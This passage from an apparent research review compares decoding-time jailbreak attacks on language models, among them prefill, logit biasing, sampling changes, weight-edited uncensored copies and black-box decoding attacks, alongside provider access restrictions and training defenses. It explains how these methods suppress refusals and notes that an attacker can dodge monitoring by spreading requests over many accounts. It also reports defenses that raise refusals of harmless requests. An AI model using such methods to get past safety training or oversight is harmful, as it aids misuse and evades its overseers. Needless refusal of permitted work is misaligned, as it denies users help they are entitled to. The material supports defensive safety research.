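| Combined models, fine-tuned helper | Next-token distributions, shared vocabulary | Fine-tuning a 7B model | About 20% | 99.2% | 4.07 | Needs the fine-tuned helper |
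| Combined models, base model as helper | Same | None | About 20% | 35.7% | 3.36 | Low success rate |
| Emulated disalignment | Same, for a base model and its aligned version | None | About 100% | About 46% (Llama 2 7B, harmful requests) | Not given | Needs a base model that already answers (about 32%) |
| Prefill, best single strategy | Control of the answer's opening | Writing the openings | Almost none per try | 32% to over 90% (six recent models, five tries) | Not given | Can skip the model's reasoning |
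| Fine-tuning the target | Weights | Under $200 for a 70B model in 2023 | None | 93.7% (Llama 2 13B, AdvBench) | Not given | New training for each model |
| Removing refusal from the weights | Weights, or a download | None if downloaded | None | 78.2% to 98.3% (three recent models, five tries) | Not given | May reduce general ability |

Prompt search has become faster since those tests. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient-free search based on best-of-N sampling. It produces natural-sounding prompts with a competitive success rate and runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier suffix attacks, so the slow search in the first row is no longer typical of prompting.

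### What the success rates counted

Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, the success rate for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model on AdvBench requests was 85.0 percent before any attack, so a score of 100 percent under attack is a gain of only 15 points. Many of the answers Vicuna gave before the attack probably were harmful, since GPT-4 gave them an average harmfulness score of 3.12, compared with 1.00 for the unattacked 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

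The phrase check was less reliable in other languages. When Zhao and colleagues put questions in French to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without an attack, the measured success rate was 38.0 percent. But the harmfulness score was only 0.90, lower than the 1.12 for the model's English answers, nearly all of which were refusals. Presumably the list of English phrases missed many of the French refusals.

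A better judge still makes mistakes, and these can change a ranking. If the true success rate is $s$, and the judge recognizes a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate will on average be

$$t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if, for example, the judge flags 76 percent of harmful answers ($t$ = 0.76) and 16 percent of harmless ones ($f$ = 0.16) for the first system, but 90 and 30 percent for the second. The judge's errors can also differ between two attacks on one system. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that garbled suffixes may lead a model to produce confused answers, which judges tend to mistake for harmful ones.

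Success rates can also mislead when the test requests don't clearly break the rules. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent for requests about political activities, despite OpenAI's rules against such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules for one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

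Chouldechova and colleagues' strongest evidence against the value of prompt attacks in general came from repeating unmodified requests. They sent 160 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful answer for 83 percent of them. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, allowing about 50 tries for each. The best jailbreak reached 88 percent on that model, and most were below 60 percent. The two studies did not judge success identically, so the five-point gap means little.

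Newer studies try to measure whether an answer would help someone do harm. In the FAR.AI tests, one of the two judges sorts harmful outputs into categories that include actionable instructions, partial information and incomplete refusals. An incomplete refusal gets a low usefulness score and doesn't count as a success unless it contains something of substance. Neither judge sees the prefill, so the attacker's harmful opening can't raise the score. But Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the instructions were correct, which would have required sensitive expertise. They expect most were correct, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

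### Which rankings hold up

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the combined-model attack with a fine-tuned helper ranks first by both success rate and GPT-4's rating. By success rate, the best temperature comes second, the optimized suffix third, and the combined-model attack with a base model as helper last. By GPT-4's rating, the order of those three is reversed.

GPT-4's ratings are too rough to rank methods with similar scores. The three published jailbreak prompts averaged between 0.33 and 0.51 on the same model, below the 1.00 it scored with no attack, yet an answer can hardly be less harmful than a refusal. Rating error is less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 1.75 and 4.07. That gap fits the earlier finding that many answers produced by changing sampling settings avoid refusal phrases without being useful. On the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the suffix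 and the best temperature had similar ratings, at 2.59 and 2.43, so temperature may not rank last on other models.

Studies still rank the suffix and sampling attacks by success rates that count one answer per request for the suffix attack and several for the sampling attack. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a fairer comparison, in which the suffix attack could use 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces during its search, to match the 392 answers in the original sampling study. Nobody in this literature appears to have run that comparison.

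Zhao and colleagues also claim, based on three 13-billion-parameter models, that their attack can surpass direct fine-tuning. The table shows their results on AdvBench, where a separate reward model scored harmfulness.

| Target | Fine-tuned: success / harmfulness | Combined models: success / harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.7% / 3.73 | 99.4% / 3.85 |
| Vicuna | 97.5% / 4.38 | 100.0% / 4.31 |
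| Baichuan | 97.9% / 4.39 | 99.2% / 4.82 |

The differences in success are small, and fine-tuning had the higher harmfulness score on Vicuna. On MaliciousInstruct, the combination scored higher for all three models. But Zhao and colleagues ran it with an exponent of 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the helpers, and fine-tuning alone has no equivalent adjustment. The combination also needs much more computation at this size, because two 7-billion-parameter helpers slightly more than double the computation for a 13-billion-parameter target. The safest reading is that the two methods work about equally well on models of this size and that a fine-tuned model takes less computation to use afterward. The comparison leaves out the 70-billion-parameter model, for which the attack was meant to save money.

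### How much ability an attacked model keeps

An attack can get past a refusal and still leave the attacker with a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by training or instructing models to refuse questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. They defined the jailbreak tax as

$$\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy of the jailbroken answers}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

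and left out requests that the model still refused. The worst result on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was a tax of 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had originally solved 93.9 percent of them, so only about 8 percent of the jailbroken answers were right. An attack that worked on a fifth of requests with no loss of accuracy would produce more than twice as many correct answers as one that always worked at this tax.

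Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning and putting many examples of compliance in the prompt both largely preserved accuracy. Accuracy fell most under an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. To test a model's own safety training, they also reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs. Two rewriting attacks got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer these problems more than 99 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 percent.

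In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 prompt jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7 percent. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, the test that required the most reasoning, and 12.0 percent on one that mostly required knowledge of biology.

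The two studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues found that they do, but Nikolić and colleagues saw no such benefit between 8 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. In Zhu and colleagues' set, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at reading ciphers. If another model garbles a problem while rewriting it, a stronger target may be unable to recover the original, although Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself.

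Neither study tested decoding attacks. These attacks probably avoid some of the loss, because they leave the request in plain words. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell further the more tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt. But decoding attacks can also degrade answers when high temperatures or excessive contrast garble the text, or when a prefill makes the model skip its reasoning.

Struppek and colleagues measured the effect of prefill on harmless questions. Without prefill, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model solved 96.2 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. With prefills that left the reasoning stage empty, as most of the successful attacks on this model did, accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every strategy. The three strategies that worked best as attacks across models lowered accuracy by 17.4, 33.9 and 37.7 points. On GPQA Diamond,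 the average drop was 14.8 points.

The loss came mostly from skipping the reasoning. A prefill that imitated the model's safety analysis and let the reasoning continue lowered the score by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The two Qwen3-Next models, which kept their usual way of working, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most strategies. Struppek and colleagues add that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning, so even the larger losses might not matter to an attacker. Most of the harmful requests they tested were of that general kind, and they did not test whether a prefilled model can solve a difficult technical problem for an attacker.

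### Prefill compared with uncensored models

The most direct test of the view that these attacks add little risk is to compare an attacked model with an uncensored copy of itself. Struppek and colleagues did this for three models, using copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusal. They sent each copy every ClearHarm request five times. The copies' success rates were 78.2 percent for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6 percent for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3 percent for GPT-OSS. They describe these rates as roughly equal to those of prefill with every available strategy, which means 115 tries.

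When each method gets five tries, the uncensored copies seem more effective than prefilling. The best general prefill strategy succeeded on about 32 percent of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, less than half the rate of that model's uncensored copy. Its success rate was about six percentage points below the uncensored copy's for GPT-OSS and roughly equal for Qwen3-Next Instruct.

Whether prefilling or an uncensored copy gave better answers depended on the model. For each request, Struppek and colleagues took the answer from each method that the judges had scored as most useful, favoring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 compare the two for clarity, completeness and depth. It preferred the uncensored copy's answer in 85.8 percent of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2 percent for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but the prefilled answer in 86.9 percent of pairs for GPT-OSS.

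Prefill attacks seem to have had far more answers to choose from, up to 115 per request compared with five for the uncensored copies. That makes the uncensored copies' lead on Qwen more impressive and prefill's lead on GPT-OSS less so. Editing the weights may also have damaged the GPT-OSS copy, which Struppek and colleagues say could happen to uncensored models in general. So prefill can match or beat an uncensored copy on some models, but for getting harmful answers from Qwen3-Next, an uncensored copy works better than prefill.

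### What a comparison with alternatives leaves out

A decoding attack adds most when no good uncensored copy of a model exists and the attacker can run the model but not train it. This is most likely just after a very large model is released. The danger is narrower than Zhao and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues describe, but the success of uncensored copies of older models doesn't remove it.

Judging each model release or attack only by the risk it adds can also hide a large total increase. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an assessment of GPT-OSS by its developer, concludes that the marginal risk of releasing the model was small. It also warns that a series of releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level, and therefore recommends considering absolute risk as well. The same could be true of attacks. If each new method is only slightly easier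 than the last, none of them changes the risk much, but together they can let amateurs carry out attacks that once required specialists.

An old attack can also become more dangerous as the models it works on improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that DeepSeek-R1's stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical as long as jailbreaks still work on it. The framework also finds that most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools. For decoding attacks, one missing figure is how long it usually takes someone to publish a good uncensored copy of a new model.

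## Whether hiding a model's probabilities prevents the attacks

Anyone can make or download an uncensored copy of a model whose weights are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private. Users can reach these models only through an interface, so each company decides how much of the decoding a user can see or change.

The argument for showing very little is that some attacks need more than the model's text. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment need its full next-token distribution, and ProMan needs control of its logits. Even partial access to the probabilities may not be enough for an attacker. Wang, Hu and Wagner note in *JULI* (2025) that an earlier attack called LINT needs the 500 most likely tokens at each step, while commercial interfaces usually report at most 20.

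### What each feature gives a user

Some interfaces report log-probabilities for each token of the answer and for a few alternatives. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* recommends using them to check the model's confidence in a classification, to build autocomplete and to evaluate answers based on retrieved documents. The log-probabilities also show an attacker which other tokens were most likely.

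Token biasing lets the user add a number to a chosen token's logit before sampling. In the toast example, adding 5 to the logit of "gravel" raises its probability from 1.2 to 64 percent. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* explains that extreme values ban or force the token. A developer might use the feature to keep a word out of a product's text. ProMan performs the same addition, but only at chosen positions, while token biasing applies it throughout the answer.

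An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefill for skipping introductory remarks, starting an answer directly in a data format and keeping the model in character during role-play. The FAR.AI tests showed that prefill is also enough for an attack on many open-weight models.

A required output format makes the decoder exclude every token that would break a given set of rules, so that another program can read the answer reliably. If $G$ is the set of tokens the rules allow at a given step, the new probability of an allowed token is

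$$P_G(v)=\frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u\in G}P(u)}$$

and every other token gets zero. Unlike top-k sampling, a format can exclude the likeliest tokens. If 99.9 percent of the probability is on a refusal and the rules leave no room for one, the remaining 0.1 percent becomes the whole distribution. Forced tool use is similar, since it requires the model to reply by calling an outside program.

### What providers have withdrawn

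In 2026, all three companies removed some of these controls from new models. The table combines entries from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefill |
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejects custom temperature, top-p and top-k |
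| July 21 | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignore custom temperature, top-p and top-k |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | No log-probabilities and no custom temperature or top-p |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejects forced tool use |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can reject prefill and custom sampling settings |

Anthropic had been moving the other way on prefill as late as January 2025, when it extended the feature to requests that use tools.

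OpenAI's restriction depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities and sampling settings from a request unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, which implies that they still offer these features in that mode. The reference page lists token biasing, with a warning that support varies by model, and lists no setting for prefill.

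Google's position on log-probabilities is harder to establish, because the evidence comes mostly from developers' complaints. One developer, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, posted an error message stating that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature, which had worked until that day. Another, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. A third complaint, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, is that a newer Google interface omits the log-probability settings.

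None of the entries in the table gives jailbreaking as a reason, so they don't show that providers were responding to decoding attacks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a related change, which restricts edits to earlier parts of a conversation to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A provider may have similar commercial reasons for hiding probabilities.

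The restrictions also vary by model, and providers can keep selling older models alongside newer ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's notes still described custom sampling settings on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker who needs a withdrawn feature may be able to get it by using a less capable model.

### Attacks with five log-probabilities or none

JULI works with much less information than the earlier attacks. Wang, Hu and Wagner assumed that an attacker could see log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step and could have the model continue a partial answer. They used a small trained network to adjust the reported values. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from 2025, the attack scored 4.19 out of 5 for harmfulness, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

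To explain why five tokens might be enough, they gave several models 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and checked whether each next token in the answer was among the model's five most likely. More than 85 percent were. They took this as a sign that harmful knowledge leaks through the reported probabilities. However, most tokens in any text are ordinary words that are easy to predict from the ones before, so the percentage would be more informative alongside the same measurement for harmless answers. The result does show that the top five tokens usually include the one an attacker needs to continue a harmful answer, whether or not the model has revealed any specialized knowledge.

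Gemini's score of 4.19 is better evidence that it stopped refusing than that its answers were useful. Wang, Hu and Wagner warn that this kind of score tends to overrate answers that merely agree to help or contain gibberish. They proposed a stricter score that emphasizes informativeness, and found that it came closest to human ratings of 120 answers.

In *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (September 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues described an attack that needs no log-probabilities, only the ability to sample text repeatedly and supply a prefill. They tested it on four endpoints (models reached through an interface) with three sets of harmful requests. The table compares it with the best of four prompt-based attacks on two of the models, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each cell gives the harmfulness score, followed by the stricter score for informativeness.

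| Model and test set | Best prompt-based attack | Text-only decoding attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, AdvBench | 4.11 / 2.82 | 4.29 / 2.88 |
| GLM-5, HarmBench | 3.89 / 2.39 | 4.14 / 2.74 |
| GLM-5, SORRY-Bench | 4.45 / 2.71 | 3.83 / 2.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, AdvBench | 2.99 / 1.80 | 3.58 / 2.27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, HarmBench | 2.62 / 1.68 | 3.57 / 2.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, SORRY-Bench | 1.81 / 1.11 | 3.67 / 2.30 |

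On GLM-5, control over decoding added little. An attack that disguises the request by rearranging its text did almost as well as the decoding attack on AdvBench and better on SORRY-Bench, without needing a prefill. On Gemini, that attack mostly failed, and the decoding attack did best on every test set. But none of the prompt-based attacks used a prefill, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decoding attack's advantage came from steering the answer and how much from choosing how it begins. A plain prefill with the same number of samples would have been a more informative baseline.

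Requiring a specific output format is another way to control decoding. Zhang, Lu and Li found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026) that requiring valid program code raised attack success by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models.

### What restriction achieves

Hiding the numbers doesn't hide everything about the distribution, because every sampled answer is evidence about it. A token with a 30 percent chance will appear in about 30 of 100 samples. If $p$ is the true probability and $n$ the number of samples, the standard error of the estimate is

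$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 4.6 percentage points in this case. Rare tokens are much harder to see. One with a chance of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all in 100 samples. A text-only interface therefore hides the compliant openings that safety training has made very unlikely, and these are the tokens that the original attacks multiply into prominence.

With prefill, an attacker can write the opening of the response and doesn't need to find those tokens. JULI and its text-only successor also need the model to continue from chosen text after every intervention. Removing prefill therefore looks like a stronger defense than removing only log-probabilities, which stops JULI but not the text-only attack. Neither attack could run as described on the Claude models that reject prefill.

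Restricting access also makes attacks slower and more expensive. An ordinary user gets a 500-token answer with one request. An attacker who chooses every token separately might need 500 requests, and one who also estimates the probabilities from 20 samples at every step would need 10,000. Wang, Li and colleagues reduce this burden by intervening only at some steps. In tests on GLM-5 and a Qwen model, their intervention changed the next-token distribution substantially at only a few positions. The attack therefore costs much less than the worst case, but still far more than one ordinary answer.

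Other attacks work without the withdrawn features. A user who can't change the temperature can still ask again, and repeated sampling at default settings was enough to get harmful answers from the older Llama 2 model. OpenAI's reference page lists an option to request up to 128 answers at once. Required formats also remain widely available. Anthropic took them out of beta in January 2026, and OpenAI supports them on GPT-6. Both companies need them because many customers' programs depend on answers in a fixed format. A model can still refuse if the format allows free text somewhere, so the risk depends on which rules a customer can impose.

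A closed provider can also watch for attacks by running classifiers during generation, as the GPT-5.6 guidance in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes, and by tracing suspicious requests to a customer. OpenAI asks developers to send an identifier for each end user, and in June 2026 it added a dashboard that shows blocked requests by identifier. Since October, Anthropic has let platforms identify their end customers so that it can restrict or ban one customer without cutting off the whole platform. Hundreds of nearly identical requests that each extend the same answer by a word would be easy to notice. But an attacker can spread them over many accounts, and Anthropic reports that distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts.

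A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up all of these measures, because users can restore any withdrawn setting and run the attack where the developer can't observe it. The strongest argument for a closed interface is therefore that it combines limited access, filtering and the ability to ban users. Hiding probabilities contributes to this but would be weak protection by itself.

### What restriction costs

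Developers lose features they were using for harmless purposes. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had to remove log-probabilities after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to measure confidence. A model can state its confidence in words, but that statement is also generated text and may not match the probabilities. Developers who used prefill to get structured data can require an output format instead, but this doesn't help much with keeping a character's voice.

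The loss is more serious for safety researchers, because the access that helps attackers also helps researchers measure a model's weaknesses. The KL divergence comparisons behind the shallow-alignment view require next-token distributions, so outsiders can make them for open-weight models but not for a closed model that returns only text. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues needed prefill to place harmful text in the middle of Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Anthropic retired that model in June 2026, although researchers can request continued access, and outsiders can't repeat the test through the public interface on its newer models that reject prefill. Success rates measured without prefill may make these models look safer without showing whether their training has become deeper.

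Rare failures are also harder to measure from text alone. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening its answer to a harmful request by complying. If the first token of that opening is among the reported alternatives, a researcher can see its low probability in a single response. With text alone, the researcher needs about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing the opening at least once. The restriction creates the same difficulty for attackers, as intended, but an attacker can stop after one success, while a researcher needs enough cases to estimate a rate.

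Giving vetted researchers log-probabilities and prefill on current models would reduce this drawback without restoring the features for everyone. Providers would still decide who gets access, so the research would be less independent than work on open weights. But outsiders could check whether a closed model's safety comes from its training or mainly from the limits of its interface.

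## Whether training or monitoring can protect a model whose decoding someone else controls

Developers who publish a model's weights can't restrict its interface, so any protection has to come from the model itself. A simple argument suggests that no such protection is possible. Whoever chooses every token can make a model output any text, however its developer trained it. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, write a logit attack as a function $A$ that replaces the model's logits at each step:

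$$z'_t = A(z_t, x_{<t}, p)$$

Here $z_t$ holds the original logits, $x_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $p$ is the request. $A$ is unrestricted, so it can ignore the original logits and give an enormous score to whichever token the attacker wants next. Even a model with random weights would then produce the attacker's text word for word.

But an attacker who does this has to know the whole text beforehand, and learns nothing from the model. Decoding-time attacks are dangerous because the attacker supplies very little, such as a short opening or a list of words to block, and the model supplies the rest. A defense therefore has to keep the model from supplying harmful knowledge that the attacker lacks, but it doesn't have to make harmful text impossible.

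An attacker's ignorance of the subject also limits how well they can steer the model's output. Anyone can recognize a refusal and block the words it usually contains, but a novice will find it much harder to tell working instructions from ones missing a crucial step.

### Training against a known attack

Huang and colleagues, who devised the attack that varies sampling settings, also proposed a defense called generation-aware alignment, which samples a model's answers under many settings and uses them to train the model toward harmless ones. This cut the attack's success rate from 95 to 69 percent. That rate reflects the worst of many answers to each request, so single answers may have improved more than it suggests. If every try on every request had the same chance of producing a harmful answer, and the attacker made 49 tries per request, the drop would mean that harmful answers fell from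 5.9 to 2.4 percent of tries. The attacker could then get back to a 95 percent success rate by making about 125 tries per request.

Zhao and colleagues tested a defense against their own attack, weak-to-strong jailbreaking. They trained the model on harmful answers using gradient ascent, which reverses the usual weight adjustments so that the answers become less likely instead of more likely. The defense lowered the attack's success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

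This is probably because an attacker can make up for lower starting odds with a larger exponent. In the earlier example with two openings, if extra training cut the large model's odds of complying to a tenth of their original value, the attack would raise the probability of complying to only 30 percent instead of 81. Increasing the exponent from 1 to 1.5 would bring it back to 79 percent.

### Teaching a model to recover

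Qi and colleagues trained a model on what to do after an attack has already got past the opening. Each of their "safety recovery examples" consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The full training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

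where $x'$ is an ordinary request and $y'$ is the answer the model gave before this training. The second term keeps the model from changing its behavior on harmless requests. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting texts break off in the middle of a harmful sentence and begin to refuse.

They used 256 of these examples to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model further. The table shows attack success rates before and after.

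| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimized suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. As intended, the training also increased the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens.

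This is strong evidence that a model can learn to recover from a forced opening. But the prefills tested were all shorter than the longest ones in training, and all came at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues later found that a model trained to recover was still much weaker against harmful text inserted in the middle of a refusal, which suggests that what the model learns is tied to the situations it was trained on.

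A prefill attack ends once the model starts to write, but Rachidy and colleagues point out that someone who changes the logits at every step can suppress a late refusal as easily as an early one, much as ProMan did.

### Deflecting instead of refusing

Strategic Deflection is a defense designed to counter attackers who suppress refusals. It trains a model to give a harmless answer on a related subject when an attacker forces it to sound cooperative, so the response contains no refusal to block. For example, a model asked how to steal from a museum might describe how museums protect their collections.

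Rachidy and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct as a harmless question on the same topic. They combined each request with each of 34 agreeable openings. For each combination, they used a Mistral model to write two answers that began with that opening, one to the harmless question and one to the original request. This gave 3,400 pairs of answers, and they used 85 percent of them for training.

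The training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid p)-\beta\log\pi(y^-\mid p)\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid p)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the harmless answer, $y^-$ the harmful one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term rewards the model for giving the harmless answer a higher probability than the harmful one. The second rewards it for making the harmless answer likely in its own right.

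The attack used to test the defense forced the model to open its answers agreeably and penalized a broad set of words associated with refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the answers to the 520 AdvBench requests were harmful.

| Model | No added defense | Recovery examples | Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 89.3% | Not tested | 8.5% |
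| Mistral, 7B | 94.7% | Not tested | 13.1% |

Recovery examples gave Llama 2 some protection, even though the attack suppressed refusals throughout the answer. Deflection gave considerably more, but the attack still got harmful answers to more than a third of the requests. Llama 2 ended up the least protected of the three models, although it had been the safest without an attack, giving no harmful answers.

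The trained models still mostly refused when asked directly for harmful content. The share of answers containing refusal language hardly changed for Llama 2 and Mistral, but it fell from 95.8 to 85.6 percent for Llama 3.2. None of Llama 3.2's answers to these direct requests were harmful, so the drop probably means that it sometimes deflected even when it wasn't under attack. If it misjudged an innocent question, the user might get an answer to a different question with no explanation. Scores on four general benchmarks changed little, but each had only 100 questions.

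The choice of training objective mattered a great deal. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a more common method, the attack still succeeded 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for CPO. DPO also rewards widening the gap between the likelihoods of the two answers, measured relative to a reference copy of the model, but it has no separate term for making the harmless answer likely. A model can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the harmful one falls further. Other answers may then become more likely, which could explain the poor result, though the experiment doesn't test this.

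Both methods used the same training settings, which may also have affected the result. *ShallowDefend* reports that DPO had almost no effect on a Qwen3 model until the researchers raised the learning rate and trained for longer. The comparison therefore shows that deflection can fail even when a model learns the stated preference, but it is weaker evidence that DPO can't work.

A more serious gap is that the test used one fixed attack that did not adapt to the defense, and the opening it forced was much like those in the training data. An attacker who noticed that the answers were evasive could prefill a few sentences of harmful text, and deflection training includes no examples of turning back from that point. The attacker could also sample repeatedly, or use an unsafe helper model to steer away from the harmless answer without having to recognize a good harmful one. Training on both recovery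 and deflection might be harder to get around, but Rachidy and colleagues tested the two only separately.

The judge counted any harmful content as a success, whether or not the instructions would work. In the sample answers, text written under attack is full of misspellings and broken sentences, probably because the attack penalizes many ordinary words. The 92.6 percent success rate for the undefended Llama 2 model may therefore overstate how much useful help an attacker would have got.

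### Putting safety into the reasoning

Developers can train a reasoning model to be cautious in its reasoning as well as in its answer. But prefill attacks had drawn harmful reasoning from several of these models even when the final answer was a refusal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the reasoning and the answer together. A grading model gives four rewards: for identifying the harmful intent, for keeping both parts free of harmful content, for making them agree, and for offering constructive advice in the answer.

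Safety training can weaken a model's mathematics and coding. To prevent this, they compare two gradients at each update, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for general reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

When the two gradients agree, the minimum is zero and the safety gradient stays as it was.

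The method worked on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. On the largest, DeepSeek-R1, the share of responses whose reasoning passed a safety test rose from 38.0 to 73.0 percent. The share of safe final answers rose less, from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, so testing only the answers would have missed most of the improvement. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average general score fell by less than a point, but the rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 4.7 to 22.3 percent, even with training to prevent this.

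Sun and colleagues also compared the trained model with its base version token by token. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two stayed high throughout the response instead of falling after the first few tokens, so the alignment is deep by the measure that Qi and colleagues introduced. But the jailbreaks they tested, including optimized suffixes, all changed the prompt, so the results don't show that the model can withstand an attacker who controls decoding. Someone who runs the model can still skip the reasoning and prefill the answer, as in the attacks on GPT-OSS.

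*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach and keeps safety concentrated near the start, where it has the model assess a request and state a decision before replying. One version of the training uses a simple rule to reward the model when its decision, a label to comply or refuse, matches what the researchers already know about the conversation and a reply comes after it. On five sets of harmful conversations, mostly with the request spread over several turns, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen3. False refusals on one test of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen3.

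Three smaller experiments, using 104 harmful requests, concern decoding directly. In the first, the researchers wrote the label themselves. A label that called for refusal made even the untrained models completely safe, much as a refusal phrase does for a base model. A label that called for compliance made the untrained models far less safe but reduced the trained models' safety much less. Training had evidently changed how the models wrote their replies as well as which label they chose.

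In the second, they forced the model to choose refusal and then prefilled part of a harmful reply. A few prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model held up well against short prefills but gradually weakened as they got longer, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. *ShallowDefend* acknowledges that its protection fails against an attacker who can prefill enough of the reply, and excludes such attackers from the threats it is meant to stop.

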